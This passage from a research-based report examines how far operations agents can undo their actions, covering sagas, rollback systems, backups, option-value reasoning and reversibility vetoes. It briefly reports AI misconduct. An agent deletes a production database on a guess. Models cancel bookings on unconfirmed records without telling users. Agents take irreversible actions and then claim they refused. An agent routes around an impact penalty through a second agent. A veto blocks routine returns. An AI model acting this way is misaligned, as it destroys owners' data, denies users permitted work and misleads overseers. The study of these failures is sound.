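| Restart a service | Yes, it interrupts requests again | Callers retry and users log in again | Lost memory and lost time |
| Charge a customer | Yes, unless the payment service detects repeats | Refund the money | A delay and perhaps a fee |
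| Delete a volume that has no other copy | No | None | The loss of the data |

Whether and how an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state. Second, whoever acts must already be able to write that state back without help. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform met the first requirement but failed the second, because only AWS staff could reach the surviving snapshot.

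People can easily disagree about whether an action meets these requirements. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, with higher ratings for tools whose effects are harder to recover from. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. No one has independently checked either set of ratings, so the comparison can't show which is more accurate.

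### Is a restart reversible?

A restart can't be undone, because no later action, including starting the program again, restores the memory that the old process held or the requests it was handling. An ordinary restart fails all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, because nobody has recorded the memory and callers have already received errors.

Software can save a process's memory and load it again later, but this would be a poor way to undo a restart. The restored memory would contain the leak or deadlock that the restart cleared, and requests that had already failed would still have failed.

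Whether a restart is compensatable depends on the service. If the service keeps user sessions in a separate store and its callers can safely repeat their requests, repeating them makes up for almost everything the restart interrupted. But if the program held the only copy of a job list in memory, the restart irreversibly loses those jobs.

Whether an action can be undone does not determine how much damage it does. A restart cannot be undone, but if an agent restarts one of ten replicas at night, when the service receives 400 requests a second, probably no user will notice. Changing the number of replicas from ten to zero can be undone by setting it back to ten. But if the agent makes that change by mistake when users are sending 1,000 requests a second, and somebody corrects it ten minutes later, about 600,000 requests will have failed, and restoring the setting will not recover them.

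Waghmare and Sufi treat reversibility separately from severity. If an owner let an agent take any reversible action without approval but forbade all others, the agent could shut down the whole service but could not restart a single replica.

### Repeating an action when the reply is lost

An agent can't always tell whether its action took place. The platform may carry out a request and then lose the connection before its confirmation reaches the agent. The agent then sees an error, just as it would if the request had failed. Repeating an idempotent action is harmless, but repeating a payment charges the customer twice.

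*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks, including payments, cloud changes and database migrations, running each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 84% of the normal runs. When they completed the normal run, they also completed the matching run with a lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Agents that just retried after an error duplicated the action in 53% of runs. The team reports that larger commercial models showed a similar gap between ordinary tasks and recovery.

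The standard protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a caller repeats a request, so the receiving service can detect the repeat and skip it. Three of the 12 tasks used services that supported these keys, and the agents always recovered without duplicates on those tasks. Three more tasks were safe for other reasons, such as a database rule that rejected a second attempt at the same migration. The services in the other six ignored the keys, and the overall share of runs with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%.

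Labeling a request makes it safe to repeat only if the service checks the label. If the service doesn't detect repeated requests, the agent should read the system's state before trying again. For example, an agent that has asked for two more replicas can count the replicas to see whether the request took effect, provided nobody else is changing the number.

### Undoing a sequence of steps

Many repairs involve several changes, and a failure halfway through can leave the system in an unintended state. Databases avoid this with transactions, which apply either all of a group of changes or none of them. Transactions are impractical for work that takes a long time or involves several independent systems, because other operations would have to wait for it to finish.

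In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative. A saga splits the work into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and gives each one a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the saga fails after step Tⱼ, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. Zhai and colleagues credit this design as a model for their classes.

Suppose an agent moves a service's traffic to a second region. It starts new replicas there (T₁), opens the network to them (T₂) and directs half the traffic to them (T₃). If the new replicas start returning errors, the agent sends the traffic back (C₃), closes the network (C₂) and stops the replicas (C₁). It undoes the steps in reverse order because, if it stopped the replicas first, half the traffic would still be going to a region where nothing could answer it.

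Unlike a database transaction, a saga exposes its intermediate states. Customers use the service between steps, and moving the traffic back doesn't undo any errors they saw in the second region. Compensation may also be incomplete. If the agent announced the move on a public status page, it could publish a correction, but some people would already have acted on the announcement. Such steps are therefore best left until the rest of the work has succeeded.

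When a user changes the instructions partway through a task, an agent can sometimes keep part of its work instead of starting over. Zhai and colleagues tested a program that finds the earliest compensatable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from there onwards, and keeps the earlier work. In tests with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting over, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. An engineer who corrects an operations agent in the middle of a repair could save time in the same way, though the tests covered event planning, travel and reports, not live services.

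### Undo and try again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four agents that repairs cloud services and can undo its changes. Two of the agents detect and diagnose the failure and have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them if they don't work. Stratus later had the highest repair rate in SREGym.

Stratus judges a repair by a severity score:

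μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

In state *s*, |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive. If the whole system is unavailable, the score is infinite.

Before a repair attempt, Stratus records the state of the system and calculates a severity score. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and Stratus calculates the score again. Stratus keeps the changes only if the score is no higher than before, a condition Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one of their examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while the service is down and then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty software image raises severity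 from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus undoes the attempt and severity returns to 15.

If every undo is exact and only one agent changes the system at a time, an attempt can never leave severity higher than it was when Stratus first detected the failure. Stratus undoes any attempt that raises the severity score, which returns the score to its value before the attempt.

But the guarantee applies only between attempts. In the example with the faulty image, severity doubled before Stratus intervened, and users had worse service in the meantime. The score also misses damage that sets off no alert, such as the loss of old customer records. Stratus therefore separately requires every action to be reversible. It refuses destructive actions or replaces them with recoverable ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it.

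The undo agent relies on Kubernetes' controllers, which bring each resource into line with its record. Before each command, Stratus saves the relevant record on a stack. To undo an attempt, it restores the records one by one, starting with the most recent. Chen and colleagues show a stack containing two changes to a Deployment and the deletion of a Pod. Restoring the Pod's record creates a similar Pod but doesn't recover the old Pod's memory, so even this "exact" undo can't reverse a restart.

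With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Stratus repaired 9 of the 13 problems in AIOpsLab, and the best of the other agents repaired 6. With only one attempt per problem, Stratus repaired 2. When it could retry but not undo, it repaired 3, because most new attempts failed in the damaged state left by the previous one. Retrying without undo also took longer, about 20 minutes per problem compared with 14. Undo added six repairs, which is a large difference, but a test with more problems could give a rather different figure.

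Stratus also repaired 9 of ITBench's 18 problems, but undo contributed little to this result. In eight problems, Stratus simply restarted the failing Pods, and the faults disappeared because the test software couldn't recognise the replacements and didn't inject the faults again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, notes that evidence for practices such as Stratus's rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

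### Saving the earlier state first

Destructive commands often have no inverse, but restoring a copy made beforehand can undo their effects. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes this one of four principles for designing agents. In its software, the language model runs in one process and a separate engine executes its actions. Within the engine, a validator checks each action, and a component called Chronicle saves the existing state before any destructive action. If a check fails, the system can return to the saved state.

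This separation prevents the model from skipping the copy, whether by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. Fokou reports that his software blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks. That figure measures how well the validator stops harmful actions, not how well Chronicle restores the state after one.

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a deletion counts as reversible only if the system has confirmed that a copy exists before the deletion starts. If the copy fails, the deletion keeps its original, more dangerous class. A copy can restore only what it contains, so saving a copy of a settings file doesn't make a payment reversible, even if the agent does both in the same task.

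Restoring one part of a system can leave it inconsistent with the rest. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database changes in place. Many tools for saving an agent's state have this limitation because they can copy files and processes on the agent's machine but not data in somebody else's service.

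Guo and colleagues' software, Planarian, undoes local and remote changes differently. For the agent's own isolated environment, it saves the files and the memory of running programs, copying only what has changed since the last save. For remote services, an intermediary between the agent and the service records how to reverse each change. When the agent updates a database, for example, the intermediary stores the original values of the affected rows as part of the same transaction, so the database can't change without a record of the old values. A rollback restores the local files and memory and applies the recorded reversals to the remote services.

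After a rollback, the agent's conversation still describes changes that no longer exist. Planarian therefore tells the agent which state it has returned to and what happened in earlier attempts, so that the agent doesn't repeat a failed fix. In tests of system and database administration, Planarian made tasks take 1% to 3% longer. The researchers also report that it improved results by up to 15 times, but that figure comes from an agent playing a Mario game.

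An operations agent mostly changes things outside its own environment, so Planarian's recorded reversals are more useful to it than the saved memory. Those reversals exist only for operations that the intermediary supports. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback similarly, as returning to a saved point and compensating for effects that have already taken place. It ranks rollback as the most technically demanding of its six ways to intervene in an agent's work.

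### Delayed deletion and separate backups

A platform can make volume deletion reversible for a limited time by disconnecting the volume at once but delaying the deletion of its data. The owner can reconnect the volume until the data is deleted. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most staff return to work. People notice a missing production database much sooner, but the service is down until somebody reconnects the volume. The delay also gives little protection if the agent's credential lets it cancel the delay and erase the data immediately.

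A backup lasts longer, but it must be kept where the action that destroys the original can't reach it, unlike the backups that PocketOS and Grigorev lost. In Wu and colleagues' terms, no minimal group that can delete the database should also be able to delete its backups. An owner can ensure this by keeping the backups in an account the agent has no credential for. Somebody else then has to restore them, but that is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of having a copy that survives the agent's mistakes.

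Restoring a backup returns the data to its state when the backup was made. The first backup that PocketOS restored was three months old. A company that backs up its data every night could still lose up to a day's data. More frequent backups reduce the loss but cost more to make and store.

Owners also need to know that their backups work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and lists what it may need besides the old settings, including compatible data formats, the right versions of tools and interfaces, feature flags, traffic routes and any migration steps. Grigorev's nightly restore test covers part of this.

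### Effects and data that rollback misses

Rollback can't undo effects outside the system. If an agent mistakenly sends customers a false warning about their accounts, they will still remember it after the company deletes the message from its server. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in their highest class, even when the agent can delete the stored message. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Task-State Governance* that "a checkpoint is not time travel". Their interface labels each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, so users can see which changes they can still recover from.

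Rollback can also destroy good data. Suppose a company that takes 20 orders a minute saves a copy of its order database at 2 p.m. An agent damages some customer addresses at 2:05, and somebody notices at 3. Restoring the copy returns the database exactly to its 2 p.m. state, which repairs the addresses but deletes the 1,200 orders that have arrived since then.

Waghmare and Sufi observed the same effect in small experiments. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file always erased the second writer's work. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. A merge, which compares the versions and reverses only the agent's changes, succeeded when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped,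 the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved.

For the order database, the equivalent of a merge is to load the 2 p.m. copy beside the live database and transfer only the damaged addresses. Planarian's row-by-row records serve the same purpose. But if a customer corrected an address at 2:30, neither the 2 p.m. address nor the agent's is right, and restoring the 2 p.m. address would erase the correction.

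Even a simple-looking undo can fail to restore the original state exactly. In SQLite, a small database program, creating a table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left behind an empty internal table. In Git, undoing a commit (a saved version) made in the middle of a merge didn't restore the record that a merge was in progress. The extra table would rarely matter, but the missing merge record could lead an agent to misunderstand the current state and continue working from it.

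Engineers and automatic scaling software may change a live system while an agent is repairing it. Stratus makes its own agents take turns, but this doesn't prevent changes by others. If an engineer raises a service's memory limit while Stratus is working on the same Deployment, restoring the saved record could remove the engineer's change.

### When the undo fails

An undo step also changes the system's state, so it can fail like any other action. The agent's credential may have expired, or the old version of the software may no longer be available. In the saga above, C₃ sends traffic back to the first region, where it can overload the replicas if automatic scaling has reduced their number in the meantime. Sah and colleagues list failure during compensation as one of five points at which a fault can affect an agent's action, but their experiments cover three of the other points and not this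 one.

Undoing a change can also require a restart. When an operator returns a Kubernetes Deployment to an earlier version of its program, Kubernetes replaces the running Pods with new ones, so the rollback carries the same disruption and risks as any other restart. During Firetiger's outage, when the platform could no longer start new tasks, a rollback could have made things worse.

Restoring every setting may not restore the service. If an agent's change sets off a retry storm, the extra requests keep the service overloaded even after the agent undoes the change. Stratus's severity score would then stay high after a complete undo, which contradicts the assumption behind its guarantee. Engineers would have to reduce the load separately.

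### When a rollback removes later fixes

Engineers often repair a bad release by returning to the last version that worked, as Honeycomb did in June 2026. This becomes harder when a company releases many changes in quick succession. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem in *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's use of AI in operations. A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers review before adding it.

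Suppose a service receives 30 changes in a week, and somebody then finds a fault in change 12. Rolling back to the version before change 12 removes 19 changes, 18 of which had nothing to do with the fault. If change 25 closed a security hole, the rollback reopens it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI programming tools to make this problem more common, because organisations are aiming for up to four times as much new code. They don't report how often such rollbacks have caused harm at Google.

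Developers can put new code behind a feature flag, so that engineers can switch off the faulty part and leave the other changes in place. Google ended the Service Control crashes of June 2025 with a switch of this kind. But a flag helps only if developers added it before the fault appeared, and switching off the code may not reverse changes it has already made to a database.

Developers can also fix forward, which means writing and releasing a correction instead of going back. This keeps all the later changes, but it puts new code into a failing system, whereas a rollback uses code that has already run there. Google wants AI tools to produce these corrections quickly. If change 12 is easy to separate from the rest, developers can instead release a version that removes only that change, but this isn't safe if later changes depend on it.

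### How often agents can undo their work

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the cycle in which these agents store, use, correct and delete information. Research has concentrated on how agents collect and retrieve information, and much less on how to recover when that information is wrong. The survey is mainly about agents' memories, permissions and records, and it doesn't claim to cover all the literature, so it can't show what proportion of agents that run live services can roll them back.

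Products offer undo more often than the survey might suggest. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 products and open-source systems for running agents, most of them for programming, along with 12 research systems. Of the 38, 34 had at least documented some form of rollback, which usually means restoring the agent's own files or earlier steps. None of the 38 offered a general way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two could clean up when a later step failed, but only by removing records that their own software had written.

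Hapuarachchi also collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in real work. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 reports, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10. One of the 15 reports about rollback described a full recovery. When a user of the programming tool Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started.

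These counts don't give a failure rate because, for 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is on GitHub, a code-sharing site where people post about faults but rarely about undo working. AI models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports do show that undo features in current products sometimes destroy users' work or leave part of the damage in place.

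Logs had better results than the features that restore an earlier state. Of 25 reports in which people used an agent's log for recovery, seven described a full recovery and none described an outright failure. A log lets a person find out what the agent changed and repair it by hand, though it restores nothing by itself.

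## Why prefer actions that can be undone, and what does the preference cost?

Even an imperfect undo is useful when an agent may have misdiagnosed a fault and will soon know more, because it can leave other repairs available to the agent or an engineer. But reversible repairs are sometimes slower, and some necessary work cannot be undone.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when development would be permanent and nobody yet knew how much people would value the land in its natural state. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when developing now looks profitable on average. This is true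 even for an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made a similar argument.

Economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the delay brings new information. An agent that will know no more in an hour than it does now gains nothing by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to companies, arguing that they should commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting.

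Outages usually meet these conditions. New measurements arrive every minute, and a failed repair is itself evidence about the cause. Agents also tend to act before the evidence is complete. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three tool-using agents with one decisive record made unavailable. Without it, the agents acted less often, but they still acted in roughly half of the runs.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in work with several steps, an early irreversible action also limits every later correction. An agent that expects to try several remedies should therefore leave any permanent one until last, when it knows most about the fault.

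Actions that can be undone are preferable because they keep later choices open, and an action with no exact inverse can do that too. A restart can't be exactly undone, but after most restarts an engineer can still roll back a release, add capacity or move traffic. The restart does erase the old process's memory, so an engineer can examine it later only if a copy was saved first.

### Ten minutes or thirteen hours

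Suppose a service is down and an agent can either change a setting or delete the service's environment and rebuild it. Changing the setting takes 10 minutes if the diagnosis is right. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent finds out after 10 minutes and needs another 10 for the correct repair. Deleting and rebuilding takes 5 minutes if the diagnosis is right. If it is wrong, the service is down for 780 minutes (13 hours), which is the reported length of Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, while the other times here are invented.

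If *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, the expected times in minutes are

*T*(setting) = 10(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 10 + 10*p*

*T*(deletion) = 5(1 − *p*) + 780*p* = 5 + 775*p*

At an error rate of 10%, changing the setting takes 11 minutes on average and deletion takes 82.5, but deletion is still the faster repair nine times out of ten. An agent's first seven deletions have a 48% chance of all succeeding, and an owner who watched them succeed might well conclude that deletion was the better method.

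The two expected times are equal when 5 = 765*p*, so deletion is faster on average only if the diagnosis is wrong less than about 0.65% of the time. The best agent in SREGym diagnosed 72.6% of problems correctly. At that rate, the expected times would be about 13 minutes for the setting and 217 for deletion. An agent that deleted things only when it had strong evidence would be right more often than its average, but it would need to be right more than 99.3% of the time for deletion to be faster.

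A quick check can be better than starting either repair immediately. Suppose a check shows for certain whether the diagnosis is right. If it is, the agent deletes and rebuilds in 5 minutes, and if not, it makes the correct repair in 10. The average is 5.5 minutes plus the time for the check. A three-minute check brings the total to 8.5 minutes, which is faster than changing the setting straight away. A ten-minute check brings it to 15.5 minutes, so the agent should skip it and change the setting, which will also show whether the diagnosis was right.

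The example also includes two different quantities called "option value". Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to somebody who has already decided to preserve, here 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 minutes. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from research on investment, is the net benefit of preserving when learning is possible, here 82.5 − 5.5 = 77 minutes. An agent whose only alternative was immediate deletion could therefore justify more than an hour of checking.

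The economic result does not hold in every case. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to the amount developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Deleting a database is an all-or-nothing choice, so the original result covers it.

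### When deletion becomes the better choice

The answer depends heavily on how long the worst case takes. If a wrong deletion takes *W* minutes instead of 780, deletion is faster on average whenever *p* is below 5 ÷ (*W* − 15).

| Time lost if deletion was wrong | Deletion is faster if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 780 minutes | 0.65% |
| 120 minutes | 4.8% |
| 60 minutes | 11% |
| 30 minutes | 33% |
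| 20 minutes | 100% |

At an error rate of 10%, deletion is the better choice if the worst case is under 65 minutes. An owner can shorten the worst case with a tested backup or a delay before the platform erases anything. Kubernetes operators routinely delete Pods because a replacement usually starts within minutes.

If every minute of downtime costs the same, doubling the price per minute doubles the cost of both repairs, so the cheaper one stays cheaper. The price matters when a wrong deletion also destroys something of value. If it destroys records worth $100,000 and downtime costs $100 a minute, deletion is cheaper only when the error rate is below 0.28%. At $10,000 a minute, the threshold rises to almost 0.65%, which is its upper limit at any price.

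If the reversible repair is slow enough, deletion is faster on average. If changing the setting takes two hours when the diagnosis is right and ten minutes more when it is wrong, its expected time at a 10% error rate is 121 minutes, compared with 82.5 minutes for deletion.

Deadlines can also reverse the answer. If a ticket sale opens in eight minutes and earns nearly all its money at once, the ten-minute repair always misses the opening, while deletion is in time nine times out of ten. The owner might reasonably accept a one-in-ten chance of 13 hours' downtime afterwards. But a company that could not survive losing its database shouldn't rely on averages.

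### Waiting also does damage

Downtime can't be undone either. Sales lost during an outage are gone, and a patient may miss an appointment because the hospital's booking system is down. An owner who regards doing nothing as safe ignores these losses. The calculation above avoids this mistake because it counts every minute of downtime, whichever repair causes it.

Some faults also leave the agent with fewer options the longer it waits. If a program is writing wrong addresses into 20 customer records a minute, it will damage 200 more records during a ten-minute investigation. The agent should then act without waiting, but still prefer an action that can be undone. It can stop the program, which interrupts the service but prevents further damage, and somebody can restart it later. Similarly, it can disconnect a suspect volume without erasing it, or disable a stolen credential without deleting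 the account.

Occasionally no reversible action will fix the problem. If a disk will fill in four minutes and the agent can free space only by deleting old logs, deleting them may be right, because losing the logs is probably less serious than leaving the database unable to write. A rule against all irreversible actions would be wrong in this case.

### Small steps that add up

An agent could make forty individually reversible changes and still leave a system that nobody can restore, even though in principle somebody could undo the changes one by one in reverse order.

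In practice, other things change between the steps. Suppose an agent moves 5% of a service's traffic to a second region every week. Sending 5% back is easy at any point. But after twenty weeks the first region is idle, and the company may have given up its servers there and assigned its engineers to other work. The agent could have undone each move on the day it made it, but the moves may have since become impossible to undo without anyone checking.

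Rules applied to one action at a time will not detect this. The owner can instead record a starting state, limit how far the system may move from it, and periodically test that the system can still return to it. That takes work and spare capacity, so the owner also needs to decide when a change has become permanent and stop maintaining the means to undo it.

### Easy undo and careless agents

An agent with an undo command might take less care. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem. In one task, an agent has to cancel a flight booking and knows only the passenger's name. Its search shows one booking but reports two matches, so the agent can't know which one the user means. Of 36 models, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of such runs, even though the action couldn't be undone.

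The researchers then repeated some of these tests with 13 of the models, telling them that the action was reversible and giving them a tool to restore the record. Models that had previously held back acted more often. The option-value argument recommends this, so it isn't necessarily careless. Zhao and colleagues count acting on an unconfirmed assumption as acceptable if the agent tells the user about it while the user can still reverse the action. But of the 12 models that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 mentioned another match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When they didn't mention it, the user had no reason to ask for the cancelled flight to be restored.

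The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second record when the search reported one, and never acted on their own guess. The undo test did not include them, so it is unclear whether a restore tool would make them less careful.

In the outage example, a reversible repair keeps its advantage even if the agent is careless. An agent that changed the setting and was wrong every time would need 20 minutes, compared with an average of 82.5 minutes for an agent that deletes and is wrong one time in ten. The advantage disappears if nobody notices the mistake, because a wrong setting that stays in place for 13 hours while the service is down does as much harm as a mistaken deletion.

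### Training agents to avoid irreversible effects

Before language models ran operations tools, researchers tried to build a preference for reversible actions into reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, breaking a vase on the way does not lower it. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward.

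Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, based the penalty on which states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state *s* from the current state *s̃* as

*R*(*s̃*; *s*) = max E[*γ*^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *s̃* to *s*, *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. If *γ* is 0.9, a state exactly two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one the agent can never reach has zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with a baseline. Moving a vase costs little because the agent can move it back. Breaking it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable.

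Two choices of baseline gave the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people's changes, such as a new release that engineers want to install. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it could repair an outage, collect the reward, and then lower its penalty by breaking the service again, because the service would still be down if the agent had never acted. The "stepwise" method, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, largely removes both incentives. But nobody can list all the states of a live service or work out which ones are reachable.

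In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which doesn't require such a list. It gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalises changes in its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. The results depend on the goals and on the weight of the penalty. If the weight is too high, the agent does nothing. Critics also found that an agent could get around the penalty by building a second agent to do the work while keeping its own measured abilities almost unchanged.

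Other researchers had agents learn from experience which changes are permanent. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) trains a function whose value rises after changes that rarely happen in reverse, and uses the rise as a penalty. It also describes a 2017 method in which a separate policy learns to return the environment to its initial state. If that policy is predicted to fail after an action, the action is probably irreversible.

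These methods need no handwritten list of dangerous actions, but they can only learn from what the agent has seen. An agent that has never deleted a database has no example to learn from, and it can't safely delete one on a live system to get an example. Logs and clocks change in only one direction, so a method that looks for one-way changes could also flag every action on a server unless somebody specifies which changes matter.

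### What a veto costs

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the preference in separate software, without changing the model's training. A person lists which tools reverse which others, and how completely. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. Each step gets a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. The software blocks any change that scores below 0.80.

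The team tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, retailer and telecoms company, with 150 runs for each combination of model, company and safety method. The veto raised the average reward for completing tasks in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the reward rose from 0.35 to 0.46 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. On retail tasks, it fell from 0.46 to 0.21 for gpt-oss-120B.

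The retail losses probably arose because the veto blocked work that customers wanted. It blocked gpt-oss-120B 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods and 103 times from processing exchanges. Returns and exchanges are a normal part of a shop's business, but they have effects outside the retailer's system that no tool can reverse.

Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In another test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed so many entries from the list that the software vetoed almost every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list, so a weak agent may do better just because it changes less. The team also warns that reward doesn't measure how much harm the veto prevented.

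The same veto would stop an operations agent from deleting a volume, which would protect the owner against accidents like the one at PocketOS. But it would also stop the agent from restarting anything, unless somebody had listed a way to compensate for a restart.

Asking for approval instead of vetoing avoids some of this loss but interrupts people. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility ratings to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs without an attack, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that asks before every change. Their software also asks before an agent sends out data it has read, which adds some requests. On these tasks, sorting changes by reversibility saved the user almost no interruptions.

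### Can language models tell what is reversible?

Preferring reversible actions helps only if someone correctly identifies which actions are reversible. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. In the outage example, suppose that one supposedly reversible repair in ten turns out to be permanent, and that when the diagnosis is also wrong, recovery takes 780 minutes instead of 20. The expected time rises from 11 minutes to 18.6. That is still far better than deletion, but the increase comes from an event that happens in only one repair in a hundred, so the owner may not see it for months.

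*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell how risky an action is. Trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, where high-risk actions have "significant or irreversible consequences", such as deleting an account or posting a review. Leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the data raised the share it recognised from 20% to 76%. Because the high-risk label combines importance with permanence, the results can't show which of the two the models misjudged.

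People also find it hard to judge whether an action can be undone. In *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), pairs of annotators classifying actions in mobile apps chose the same category of reversibility only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.8% when judging whether repeating an action has the same effect. Some of these disagreements may be minor, since the categories separate actions that take one step to undo from those that take several. But a model's score against such labels is hard to interpret when annotators often disagree.

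*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then reported that they had refused. They may have detected the danger too late, or simply misreported what they did.

None of these tests measures whether a model can tell if a particular command to a live service can be undone. Knowing the command well may not be enough, because whether it can be undone may change within minutes. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent saved a change in Git and a colleague then saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest save removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

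## How can the repairs open to an agent be limited before it acts?

An owner who doesn't trust a model to recognise irreversible commands can decide in advance which commands it can give. The usual method is a fixed list of typed actions, each with a declared target, effect and way of recovery. For example, the agent can request a restart of the service "api" but not the deletion of a volume, because only the restart is on the list.

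Few published systems let an agent change anything. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 operations systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise a person, six investigate without making changes, and two can make them. Both work within a restricted set of actions, and neither has evidence from a controlled comparison on a live service.

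Two designs from 2026 limit an agent's repairs before it acts. Bindschaedler's revision of microreboot restricts what an agent can request and which services it can affect. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which also simulates each repair before deciding whether to run it.

### Seven permitted actions

In Bindschaedler's design, the agent writes a plan made of typed actions, and a small trusted program, the microkernel, checks the plan and executes it. Bindschaedler takes the idea from databases. A database accepts statements in a defined language, SQL, and carries them out itself instead of letting other programs write directly to its memory.

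| Action | What it does | Class | Way of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Stops a service and starts it again | Restartable | Run it again |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensatable | RestoreTraffic |
| RestoreTraffic | Lets traffic return | Reversible | Drain |
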